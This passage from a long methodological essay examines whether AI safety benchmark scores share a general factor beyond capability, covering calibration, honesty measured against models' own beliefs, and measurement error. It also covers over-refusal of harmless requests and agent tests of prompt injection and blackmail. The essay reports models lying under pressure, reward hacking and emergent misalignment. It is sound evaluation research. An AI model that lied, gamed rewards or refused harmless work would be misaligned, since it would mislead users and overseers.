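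| GPT-4o mini | 71.4% | 45.3% | 21.4% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.6% | 53.5% | 20.8% | 72% |
| Grok 2 | 72.5% | 63.0% | 14.2% | 82% |

(In the remaining cases, the model avoided a clear answer or had no consistent belief. The last column is calculated from the two before it.) These models know about equally much, so differences in factual knowledge can't explain a 35-point gap in lying. But each of the five models comes from a different developer, so we can't tell which of the many differences between them matters. The comparison also leaves out the other 27 models in the results.

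### Fixed effects for models and languages

Researchers can use fixed effects for models and languages as well as for developers. Subtracting a model's baseline removes everything that stays the same about that model, including things nobody has measured.

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models in the main languages of ten countries. For each country, it included 450 disguised harmful requests that reflected local conditions, such as fraud involving South Korea's lump-sum housing deposits. It also included 100 everyday tasks that contained a cultural mistake as a minor detail, such as a plan to throw away bread in Türkiye, where people consider this disrespectful. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that produced unsafe help, and cultural sensitivity is the share of relevant replies that pointed out the mistake.

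The models also answered 500 questions from a multilingual version of MMLU in each language. Across the 100 model-language pairs, MMLU accuracy had a correlation of −0.47 with attack success and 0.84 with cultural sensitivity, so more knowledgeable models looked safer on both tests. Choi and colleagues then removed the averages for each model and each language. For model $m$ and language $l$, this turns a score $x_{ml}$ into

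$$x_{ml} - \bar{x}_m - \bar{x}_l + \bar{x}$$

where $\bar{x}_m$ is the model's average, $\bar{x}_l$ is the language's average and $\bar{x}$ is the overall average. For example, attacks on GPT-5.4 in Korean succeeded 45.3% of the time. Its average over all languages was 47.1%, the average for Korean was 52.8%, and the overall average was 44.8%, so the adjusted score is −9.8 points. GPT-5.4 was harder to attack in Korean than its general record and the difficulty of Korean would suggest.

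After this adjustment, the correlation with MMLU fell to −0.03 for attack success and 0.23 for cultural sensitivity. These correlations only measure whether a model that scores unusually well on MMLU in one language is also unusually safe in that language. They don't show whether more capable models are safer, because the adjustment removes all average differences between models, including differences in capability. The remaining differences in MMLU accuracy may also be mostly noise, since the language averages only ranged from 84.4% to 89.2% and each model's score in one language has a margin of error of about 3 points.

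Choi and colleagues' scores also make it possible to calculate how jailbreak resistance and cultural sensitivity relate to each other across the same 100 pairs:

| Adjustment | Correlation between jailbreak resistance and cultural sensitivity |
|---|---|
| None | 0.66 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.54 |
| Model and language averages | −0.08 |

MMLU accuracy alone would produce a correlation of only 0.47 × 0.84, or about 0.39. A researcher who adjusted only for MMLU might therefore report a strong link between the two safety properties that capability doesn't explain. But the link comes almost entirely from stable differences between ten models. The two Claude models resisted attacks and noticed cultural mistakes, while Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 did badly at both. Their developers' priorities could explain this, or a real effect of one property on the other during training. Fixed effects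 for models remove both influences, so the −0.08 doesn't rule out synergy.

Matching models by exam score again shows that the score may be a poor guide to safety. The South Korean model A.X-K1 scored 82.4% on MMLU in Korean and GPT-5.4 scored 84.6%, a difference within the margin of error. Attacks in Korean succeeded against A.X-K1 90.0% of the time, twice as often as against GPT-5.4. A.X-K1 detected 7% of the cultural mistakes, compared with 75% for GPT-5.4.

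Developer fixed effects are less drastic because they keep the differences between models from the same developer. However, a developer's newer models are often more capable and have also had more safety training, and fixed effects don't separate the two.

### Holding the base model constant

Comparing versions of one base model removes differences in size, architecture and pretraining. For example, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues tried two ways of making Llama-2 models more honest. A system prompt asking for honest answers raised the honesty score by 12.2 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 8.8 points for the 13-billion-parameter one. They also trained small additional weights to move the model's internal activations towards those it has when told to be honest, which raised the scores by 6.6 and 13.1 points respectively.

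Pretraining can't explain these gains, and a one-sentence instruction doesn't give a model more knowledge. But an intervention can change several properties at once, as adversarial training did for image classifiers. The honesty score also counts evasive answers as honest, so some of the improvement may come from evasion. Results from two models in one family may not hold for other models.

Ren and colleagues, in their study of safetywashing, doubt that researchers will keep to rules such as holding the model constant. Early research on robustness to image corruptions used measures that adjusted for capability, but later work moved to measures that correlated more closely with it. Developers have a strong incentive to use a larger model if it scores higher on a popular benchmark. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend benchmarks that control for capability by design.

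### Calibration without the effect of accuracy

Ren and colleagues' main example of built-in control is calibration. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between a model's predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes. In its simplest form, it uses only the model's confidence in its chosen answer and counts the outcome as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

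Take all the answers that a model gave with confidence $c$, and let $a(c)$ be the share that were right. The average squared difference between $c$ and the outcomes is $(a(c)-c)^2$ plus the variance of the outcomes, which is $a(c)(1-a(c))$. Averaging over all levels of confidence $C$ gives

$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(a(C)-C)^2\right]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[a(C)(1-a(C))\right]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

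The root-mean-square calibration error is the square root of the calibration term alone. Three invented models show the difference, each with the same confidence in all its answers. Lower scores are better on both measures.

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score | Root-mean-square calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
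| B | 50% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| C | 90% | 100% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Model C has by far the best Brier score, although A is perfectly calibrated and C is overconfident. Being overconfident by ten points adds only 0.01 to the score, while raising accuracy from 50% to 90% lowers it by 0.16. Across models that differ widely in accuracy, the Brier score therefore mostly measures accuracy.

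Results for real models show the same pattern. With both measures scored so that higher is better, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.955 with MMLU accuracy across chat models, compared with 0.201 for root-mean-square calibration error. The figures were 0.986 and 0.025 for base models, and 0.985 and 0.152 for image classifiers. The Brier score is still useful for comparing calibration methods on a single model, where accuracy changes little.

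Refinement depends partly on accuracy, but dropping the refinement term also discards information about how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 75% of the time and always 75% confident has no calibration error, but its confidence doesn't help users find its mistakes.

Calibration error can also depend on accuracy. In Shen's small models, the two were closely linked because the models always stated high confidence. Ren and colleagues instead used the probabilities that models assigned to the possible answers, which can vary with how much a model knows. Even a measure designed to exclude accuracy therefore needs to be checked for a link to it whenever the models or the method of eliciting confidence changes.

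### Honesty without the effect of knowledge

MASK controls for knowledge by comparing a model's statement under pressure with its own belief rather than with the facts. Across 1,500 situations, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues avoided prompts that claimed new evidence, which might change what the model believes. To check that a belief was consistent, they asked the model about it neutrally three times and, for yes-or-no facts, added two related questions. Another language model converted all the answers into definite claims. On 150 examples, the final verdict agreed with human labels 86.4% of the time.

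Cases where a model has no belief account for part of the negative correlation between training compute and honesty. When Ren, Agarwal and colleagues excluded these cases, the correlation weakened. It disappeared when they also used a stricter measure, which counts a model as lying if it lies in any of ten attempts.

The Qwen2.5 family shows how much the scoring matters among models from one developer:

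| Parameters (billions) | Accurate | Lied | Honest | Lies as a share of lies and honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20.8% | 15.4% | 15.9% | 49% |
| 1.5 | 28.8% | 26.9% | 25.7% | 51% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 33.8% | 30.7% | 52% |
| 7 | 51.6% | 39.0% | 28.9% | 57% |
| 14 | 64.4% | 47.7% | 26.5% | 64% |
| 32 | 63.7% | 43.9% | 28.7% | 60% |
| 72 | 66.0% | 49.2% | 23.2% | 68% |

The largest model lied more than three times as often as the smallest. Among cases where a model had a belief and gave a clear answer, the share of lies rose much less, from 49% to 68%. In the Llama 3.1 family, this share did not rise steadily with size. It was 56%, 62% and 56% for the models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

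Honesty scores on Scale AI's *MASK* leaderboard, last updated in September 2025, ranged from about 43 to 96 out of 100. Evasive answers and missing beliefs made up about 25% to 35% of cases for every model, so differences in them could account for only about 10 points of that 53-point range. Reasoning had no consistent effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher with extended reasoning (82.1) than without it (72.3), but o3-mini's score fell from 49.7 at low reasoning effort to 48.9 at medium and 46.8 at high.

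*XL-SafetyBench* uses a similar design to separate cultural knowledge from its use. When users asked directly about the planned action, GPT-5.4 recognised the cultural problem 84.9% of the time and Grok 4.20 83.9%. When the same problem was a detail in a longer task, the figures were 64.4% and 25.4%. The two models had nearly equal knowledge but differed greatly in how often they used it. The longer tasks also differ from the direct questions in other ways, including length, so the drop isn't purely due to models failing to apply what they know.

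### Errors in the capability score

Adjusting for a capability score removes only the part of capability that the score measures. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates this with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. In simulated data for 120 days, their correlation was 0.49. Adjusting for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but adjusting for people's rough ratings of how hot it felt reduced it only to 0.33, because the ratings were too noisy to remove the whole effect of temperature.

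Reliability is the share of a score's variance that reflects true differences instead of random error. Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, derive how a control's reliability affects the result when the control fully explains the link between two other variables. If the safety scores A and B have correlations $r_{AC}$ and $r_{BC}$ with true capability, and the capability score has reliability $\lambda$, the partial correlation is not zero but

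$$\frac{(1-\lambda)\,r_{AC}\,r_{BC}}{\sqrt{(1-\lambda r_{AC}^2)(1-\lambda r_{BC}^2)}}$$

If both correlations are 0.8 and the reliability is also 0.8, this is 0.128 / 0.488, or about 0.26. The table shows the results for other reliabilities.

| Reliability of the capability score | Partial correlation when the true value is zero |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 0.26 |
| 0.7 | 0.35 |
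| 0.5 | 0.47 |

A larger sample makes this error more likely to appear statistically significant. By a standard approximation, a false partial correlation of 0.26 would be significant in about a quarter of samples of 26 independent models, but in more than four fifths of samples of 121. Testing more models reduces random variation in the estimate but doesn't make the capability score more reliable.

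A more reliable capability score is always worth having, because making only the control more reliable always shrinks the false correlation. Westfall and Yarkoni found that false positives were most common when reliability was moderate, which seemed to suggest that a slightly better control could produce more of them. Zoh and colleagues show that this pattern arises because Westfall and Yarkoni changed the reliability of the predictor and the control together.

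Combining many benchmarks is the easiest way to improve reliability. If $K$ benchmarks have an average correlation of $\bar{r}$ with one another, the reliability of their average as a measure of what they share is

$$\lambda = \frac{K\bar{r}}{1+(K-1)\bar{r}}$$

For the 12 capability benchmarks in the safetywashing study, which have an average correlation of 0.675, this gives a reliability of 0.96. The false partial correlation in the example would fall to 0.07. A single typical benchmark would have a reliability of about 0.68 and leave a false partial correlation of 0.37, which is a good reason not to use MMLU alone. But the formula only accounts for random error. If all the benchmarks leave out an ability that matters for safety, such as long-term planning, adding more benchmarks of the same kind won't fix that.

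The partial correlation of 0.31 between the two kinds of robustness in Deniz and colleagues' data was calculated by assuming that each correlates at 0.8 with capability. It also depends on the reliability of the capability score, and would be zero at a reliability of about 0.85 and negative below that. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate the underlying variable and the measurement error together from several indicators. These models give the right error rates only if their assumptions hold, so it also makes sense to report how the answer changes with the assumed reliability.

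### Capability scores that stand in for model size

Kearns examined what a general capability factor represents, using the results of 4,395 open models on 19 reasoning and language tasks. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he removed the part of each score that parameter count predicted. Model size therefore explained some of the agreement between tasks, but most of it remained.

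A standard factor analysis found one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. Parameter count explained 47% of the variation in this factor, even though it was not an input to the analysis. Kearns therefore regards the factor as a proxy for scale. His alternative, the structured capabilities model, assumes that size influences several underlying capabilities, and that these capabilities and measurement error determine the scores. It also transforms the scores to allow for the S-shaped curve that accuracy often follows as models grow. This model found three main factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

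The evidence that size created the dominant factor is weaker than this suggests. Kearns also fitted a model with the same transformation but without parameter count, which found nearly the same three factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%. The transformation seems to have split the dominant factor, rather than the inclusion of size. Including size improved the two measures of fit that penalise complexity but worsened the others. The structured model also predicted results on unseen tasks better than principal components on average, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

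Parameter count is a poor substitute for a capability score in safety research. If size is treated as a measure of capability with a reliability of 0.47, adjusting for it in the example above leaves a false partial correlation of about 0.48. But larger models tend to come from developers with more money, so adjusting for a capability score that closely follows size may also remove some of the effect of safety spending. None of Kearns's tasks measured safety, so his results can't show how large that effect is.

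### Curves, narrow ranges and small samples

A straight line is the wrong adjustment if safety scores rise with capability and then level off. The line will predict scores that are too low for models in the middle and too high for the weakest and strongest models. If two safety scores follow the same kind of curve, both will have positive residuals for the middle models and negative residuals for the weakest and strongest, which makes the residuals correlate.

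The choice of curve can also determine whether a link appears. Tieman and Markou asked whether models that write differently also make different mistakes. One of their measures had a correlation of −0.269 with shared mistakes before adjusting for capability. Adjusting with a straight line weakened the correlation to −0.077, with a confidence interval that included zero. A quadratic curve gave −0.140 and ranks gave −0.148, and neither interval included zero, so in this case the straight line hid a link rather than creating one. Plotting the data before choosing a curve is worthwhile, and a conclusion that depends on the choice is a reason for concern.

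A narrow range of models weakens correlations. Across the ten models in *XL-SafetyBench*, attack success and cultural sensitivity had a correlation of −0.74, but among the seven closed models it was only −0.27. If $u$ is the spread in the narrower group divided by the spread in the full group, a correlation of $r$ shrinks to roughly

$$\frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

The closed models' attack success rates had about two thirds of the full spread, which alone would weaken the correlation from −0.74 to about −0.60. With only seven closed models, the confidence interval for their correlation of −0.27 runs from about −0.85 to 0.61, so this result doesn't show that the link is absent among them.

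A narrow range also makes the capability score less reliable. Suppose a score has a reliability of 0.9 across all models. Among leading models, if the standard deviation of true capability is half as large, the same random error lowers the reliability to about 0.69. Comparing only leading models therefore reduces the confounding but makes the rest harder to remove.

A strong correlation in a small sample of models can weaken as the sample grows. In Wang and colleagues' tests of agents, the correlation between one safety measure and MMLU fell from 0.85 with the first nine models to 0.16 with 20.

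Finally, if capability is a mediator, even a perfect adjustment gives only the direct effect.

### A procedure for testing a claimed synergy

Suppose someone claims that training a model to resist jailbreaks also makes it more honest. A reasonable test would go as follows:

1. Decide whether the claim is about the total effect on honesty or only the effect that doesn't pass through capability.
2. Train several copies of one base model to resist jailbreaks. Train the same number on an equal amount of unrelated data, since any extra training may change honesty.
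3. Measure honesty against each model's own beliefs, and report lies, honest answers, evasions and missing beliefs separately. Check over-refusal too, because a model that declines everything never lies.
4. Measure capability before and after training with about ten varied benchmarks. Report the total effect on honesty before any adjusted figure.
5. Repeat the experiment with base models of different sizes and from different developers.
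6. If only cross-model data are available, plot both scores against capability, then calculate the partial rank correlation for several plausible reliabilities of the capability score. Add developer baselines if there are enough models from each developer. A correlation that survives all this is a reason to run the experiment, because shared training recipes could still explain it.

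## Whether a general safety factor remains after capability is removed

A general safety factor would be a common cause of many safety scores, distinct from general capability. If one exists, models that do well on one safety test should tend to do well on very different ones, even among models with equal capability and similar training recipes. A correlation between two refusal tests would not be enough to show that one exists, because both measure the same property.

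Suppose a model's score on safety test $i$ is

$$A_i = c_i C + s_i S + e_i$$

where $C$ is capability, $S$ is a general safety factor unrelated to capability, and $e_i$ is everything that affects only that test. If $C$ and $S$ both have a standard deviation of 1, the covariance between two scores is $s_i s_j$ after adjusting for capability. For $S$ to be a general factor, $s_i$ has to be positive for nearly every test. A developer who works on every safety property at once would produce the same pattern, so adjusting for capability is only half of the test.

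Factor analysis and principal component analysis can estimate how many common causes are needed to explain a table of scores, but both will find apparent factors even in unrelated scores, because some scores correlate by chance. Parallel analysis addresses this by comparing the results with those from many random tables of the same size. It keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue (the amount of variance it accounts for) exceeds the corresponding eigenvalue in most of the random tables, usually 95%. A factor that passes is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could still reflect general capability.

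### A single factor in tests of behaviour under pressure

The strongest case for a single factor comes from *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026), which tested 24 leading models from nine developers on 904 scenarios. The scenarios covered 37 behaviours, such as sycophancy, privacy protection, strategic deception and acceptance of correction, and put the models under pressure. In one example, a user claims business experience to get the model to withdraw a sound criticism. Claude Opus 4.5 scored every response from 1 to 5.

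The correlations between behaviours averaged 0.54, and 95.3% of them were positive. The first principal component accounted for 60.2% of the variance. It was the only component to exceed the threshold from random data, with an eigenvalue of 22.3 against 5.3.

Capability accounts for about half of the component's variance. Among the 19 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the component correlated at 0.72 with that score. If capability affects the behaviours only through this component, removing it would lower the eigenvalue from 22.3 to 10.7, still about twice the threshold. But the correlation's 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.88. At the upper limit, the eigenvalue would fall to about 5, which chance could produce.

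Differences between developers could explain much of the remaining factor. Three Anthropic models were among the top four, and the three Mistral models came last. Differences between developers account for 85% of the variance in overall alignment, calculated from the published scores, compared with about 35% expected for random groups of the same sizes. Developers also differ in capability, so the 85% doesn't measure safety training alone. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that the factor could arise because developers apply similar training to many objectives.

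Using a single judge, Claude Opus 4.5, may also have strengthened the factor. If the judge tends to rate a certain style of answer more favourably, models that write in that style will get better scores on all 37 behaviours. This probably isn't the main explanation, because the judge's scores correlated at 0.84 with average human ratings on 50 scenarios.

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports a much weaker pattern among OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5. The tests covered reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), scheming, factuality, sycophancy and other behaviours. The mean rank correlation between tests was 0.107, and the first component accounted for 28.2% of the variance, compared with the 15% to 21% expected by chance.

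All the models come from OpenAI, so differences between companies can't explain this pattern, although OpenAI's training methods changed between releases. Capability could still explain part of it, since these figures are not adjusted for it. The factor is also weak. Two tests with a correlation of 0.107 share only about 1% of their variance, and the stronger correlations were within particular groups of tests. A model's score on one of these tests would usually be a poor predictor of its score on another.

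### Three factors in refusal and truthfulness benchmarks

With a different set of tests, a single factor fits badly. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected responses from 192 models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 questions in total. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. In the version they used, the probability that model $m$ gives the response the benchmark rewards on question $j$ is

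$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_m-b_j)}}$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty and $a_j$ is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. If its ability is one unit higher and the discrimination is 2, the chance is 88%.

Each model's ability was estimated separately for each benchmark, and factor analysis was then applied to the eight abilities of the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. The one-factor model's RMSEA, which measures how far the predicted correlations are from the observed ones, was 0.32, while a close fit would be below 0.06.

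| Factor | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB (harmful requests), and OR-Bench-Hard (harmless requests that look harmful) with the opposite sign |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer (requests a model should decline) |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench (harmful requests) and Health-ORSC (health-related requests) |

Truthfulness and refusal strictness were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01. Refusal strictness and contextual harm had a correlation of 0.65.

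The third factor is the least secure. Only two benchmarks define it, and they are the only two of the eight that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues scored by string matching, which means searching the response for particular phrases. The factor could therefore partly reflect the scoring method. The researchers also fitted models directly to the individual questions, and one standard criterion favoured two dimensions. They regard only the existence of at least two dimensions as robust, and describe the factor names as summaries rather than validated concepts. For example, one of the two benchmarks behind the truthfulness factor is a refusal test.

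The study did not adjust for capability, so its factors could partly reflect capability, and even the correlation of 0.01 between truthfulness and refusal strictness could be misleading. If truthfulness correlates with capability at 0.6 and refusal strictness does at −0.3, their partial correlation after controlling for capability is 0.25, which would suggest that capability had hidden a modest link. If refusal strictness instead correlates with capability at 0.3, the partial correlation is −0.22.

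Capability is much less likely to explain the trade-off within refusal. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench had correlations of −0.67 to −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard, so models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. For capability alone to produce a correlation of −0.67, it would have to correlate at about 0.82 with one score and −0.82 with the other. A general safety factor that covers both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones is therefore unlikely, with or without adjusting for capability.

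The best single factor mostly measured how readily a model refuses. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted one dimension to all the questions, its loadings were 0.92 for HarmBench, 0.90 for SORRY-Bench and −0.64 for OR-Bench-Hard. Few people would call this dimension general safety, because a model could score well on it by refusing almost everything.

The choice of tests probably explains much of the disagreement with Petrova and Burden. Their judge rewarded answers that were both appropriate and helpful, so a blanket refusal shouldn't have earned full marks. Separate benchmarks show the conflict between refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones, while a combined score can hide it.

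### Agent-safety benchmarks

Wang and colleagues did adjust for capability, but with far fewer models. They examined four benchmarks for agents. R-Judge tests whether a model recognises unsafe behaviour in records of other agents' actions. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys instructions an attacker has hidden in its data, and AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks. Only five models completed AgentDojo, so the main comparison used the other three benchmarks.

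| Pair of benchmarks | Models | Rank correlation | Range when leaving out one developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge and InjecAgent | 21 | 0.30 | 0.03 to 0.48 |
| R-Judge and AgentHarm | 18 | 0.02 | −0.22 to 0.39 |
| InjecAgent and AgentHarm | 19 | −0.33 | −0.51 to −0.23 |

The R-Judge score here is the share of safe records that the model correctly called safe. The apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm among the first seven models (a correlation of −0.64) disappeared when all 18 models were included. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups gave a correlation of at least 0.5, either positive or negative.

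In a principal component analysis of these three scores together with MMLU and GPQA, both capability tests loaded on the first component in the same direction as R-Judge and InjecAgent, while AgentHarm loaded in the opposite direction. Parallel analysis on the ranks retained no factors, so even the component that looked like capability was no stronger than chance could produce in a table this small.

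One association survived adjustment for MMLU and GPQA: AgentHarm had a partial correlation of 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks on another benchmark, StrongREJECT. Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so this is agreement between two measures of one property. AgentHarm's partial correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional office scenarios was only 0.13. The 0.72 estimate is also imprecise. Its interval, which allows for similarity between models from the same developer, runs from 0.17 to 0.97, and would include zero if two models without valid AgentHarm results turned out to be very safe.

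AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest models, had the highest safety score (0.89), possibly in part because it couldn't complete the tasks. Safety-only scoring like this is common. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) classifies 24 of 40 agent benchmarks as measuring safety without usefulness. If several such benchmarks go into one factor analysis, inability or excessive caution could look like general safety.

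Capability correlated positively with success on ordinary customer-service tasks (0.60) but negatively with safety in the blackmail and leaking scenarios (−0.44). The negative correlation weakened to −0.16 when the sample grew from 21 models to 40, and the confidence intervals for −0.44 and −0.16 both include zero. Among the 19 added models alone, the correlation was 0.07. These results don't support a general rule that more capable models are either safer or more dangerous. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether agents choose harmful tools, likewise reports only a weak relationship between capability and safety.

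After Wang and colleagues adjusted for capability, differences between developers accounted for roughly a third of the variation in safety on the blackmail and leaking scenarios and more than half of the variation in jailbreak resistance. o3-mini, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3 had similar capability scores but behaved safely in 99%, 70% and 19% of the blackmail and leaking decisions, respectively. DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral Large did badly on both these scenarios and the jailbreak test. A general safety factor could explain this, but so could some developers doing more safety work of every kind.

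The study was too small to rule out a moderate general factor. With 18 models, it had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.62, but only about a 35% chance of detecting one of 0.4. The adjustment for capability also covered only knowledge and question answering, so it may have missed planning and tool use, which matter more for an agent.

### One dimension within a single property

A single factor is easier to find when every test measures the same property. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested refusal of harmful requests in ten languages and 18 categories of harm, including theft, weapons and self-harm. They took any ratio above 3 between the first and second eigenvalues as sufficient for a single dimension. The ratio was 7.37 on their main dataset, MultiJail. On a second dataset, XSafety, it was 3.31, which they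 call borderline.

A model that refuses to help with theft will usually refuse to help with weapons too, which suggests that refusal is a coherent property. However, the tests didn't measure truthfulness, calibration or over-refusal. The sample is also effectively smaller than 61 configurations, because Zhang and colleagues ran 16 models at different sampling settings, and each model's abilities barely changed between settings. Sixteen of the configurations were versions of Grok, several of which were much less safe than the rest. A difference between Grok and the other models could by itself produce much of the shared dimension.

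*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) finds similar consistency in how well 14 models work out what a user wants done. The models' rankings on different tasks agreed fairly well (0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1). On two sets of tasks where capability varied, 39% of the variance in alignment was unrelated to capability, though for one set the evidence that this share was above zero was borderline. This is good evidence that the property is distinct from capability, but it doesn't show whether models that understand their users better are also more honest or harder to jailbreak.

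### Emergent misalignment

Experiments that change one model provide better evidence of a shared factor than correlations across models. For creativity, *AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) found that one factor explained 81.5% of the variance in performance across 83 models, then tested whether that factor was just reasoning ability. Telling a model to be creative raised its scores far more than turning on its reasoning did.

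In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, could make it behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control in which the training data presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. Because the code and model size were the same in both cases, a loss of capability from learning bad code is unlikely to explain the misalignment.

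*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures how eight behaviours changed after such fine-tuning across many combinations of model and dataset. The first component explained 77.5% of the variance in the changes, with positive loadings on all eight behaviours. A single number therefore describes fairly well how much a model changed, though not which behaviours changed most. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also describe the effect as broad but uneven.

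*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* locates part of the mechanism inside the models. A persona is a kind of character or author whose behaviour the model can imitate. The paper identifies a small set of directions in a model's internal activations that exist before fine-tuning and that four unrelated kinds of harmful training data have in common. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had received no harmful fine-tuning produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of cases.

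*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) obtained similar results by strengthening or weakening individual features in four open models. These changes made aligned models misbehave up to 62% of the time and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. But fine-tuning on harmful documents written by people did not reliably cause broad misalignment, while fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same documents did. So a shared internal cause exists, but not every kind of harmful training data activates it.

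Breaking many safety properties at once doesn't prove that one can improve them all at once. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether training on beneficial behaviour in one area improves behaviour in others. They replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with health conversations that rewarded beneficial behaviour, and compared the resulting model with one trained on the standard data using the same amount of computation. The health-trained model scored higher on 17 of 19 tests outside health, and its average across all 19 was 11.3 percentage points higher. On programming tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, its score for avoiding reward hacking was 0.400, compared with 0.136 for the standard model.

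This is the best evidence that training can change a factor shared by many safety tests. In a related experiment with conversations from many domains, rewarding beneficial behaviour improved results on seven of ten representative tests. Rewarding general helpfulness on the same conversations significantly improved none of them, so the subject matter alone doesn't explain the improvement.

Two gaps remain. First, the multi-domain training also raised capability scores, by 4.7 points on GPQA and 7.1 on a software engineering test, so increased capability may have mediated some of the gain. Second, the researchers rewarded beneficial behaviour in general, which in their framework includes honesty, caution and openness to correction. The health experiment shows transfer from one domain to others, but not whether training honesty alone would improve caution.

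### Why a factor within one model may not appear across models

A shared internal cause only produces correlations across models if the models differ in it. Suppose two safety scores are each the sum of a shared persona tendency and an unrelated part that affects only that score. Their correlation is the share of the variance that comes from the persona:

$$r = \frac{\sigma_{\text{persona}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{persona}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{specific}}^2}$$

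| Group of models | Standard deviation of persona tendency | Standard deviation of specific part | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model after different harmful fine-tuning | 2 | 0.5 | 0.94 |
| Released models from different developers | 0.3 | 1 | 0.08 |

These figures are invented, but the difference they illustrate is realistic. Harmful fine-tuning can change a model's persona drastically, while commercial developers all train their models to act as helpful assistants. Released models probably differ less in persona than in capability, refusal policy and the risks their developers worked on. Persona affects both scores as strongly in one group as in the other, but a factor analysis of the released models would probably miss it.

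A strong factor can also appear across released models when training one property never changes another, because some developers spend more on safety than others. Such a factor is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for safety training to transfer within one model.

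## Properties that rise together across models but trade off within one model

Two safety properties can rise together from small models to large ones even if improving one in any given model makes the other worse. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in pooled data disappears or reverses within the groups. Suppose a developer makes two versions of a model at each of three sizes and gives the second version extra training in truthfulness.

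| Model | Truthfulness, first version | Refusal of harmful requests, first version | Truthfulness, second version | Refusal of harmful requests, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40 | 50 | 45 | 45 |
| Medium | 60 | 70 | 65 | 65 |
| Large | 80 | 90 | 85 | 85 |

Across all six versions, the two scores have a correlation of about 0.95. But at every size, the version that is five points more truthful is five points worse at refusing. The positive correlation comes from the differences between sizes, which are much larger than the differences within a size.

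The comparison across models is the right one for predicting an unfamiliar model's refusal score from its truthfulness score. The best-fitting line predicts 4.8 more points of refusal for every five points of truthfulness, and this will work as long as developers keep making models in the same way. A developer who wants to know how truthfulness training will change a particular model's refusal score needs the comparison between models of the same size, which shows a loss of five points.

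Controlling for capability gives the developer's answer here only if the capability score is almost perfectly reliable. If true capability rises in equal steps with size, controlling for it gives a partial correlation of −1. With a score whose reliability is 0.96, as it is for the 12 benchmarks in the safetywashing study, the partial correlation would be about +0.26. The sign is wrong for any reliability below about 0.977, because so little of the variation lies within each size.

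Ai2's Tülu 3 models show a similar pattern in real data. Preference tuning raised truthfulness and lowered safety in both the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter models, yet the larger final model scored higher than the smaller one on both measures.

### Several properties before and after preference training

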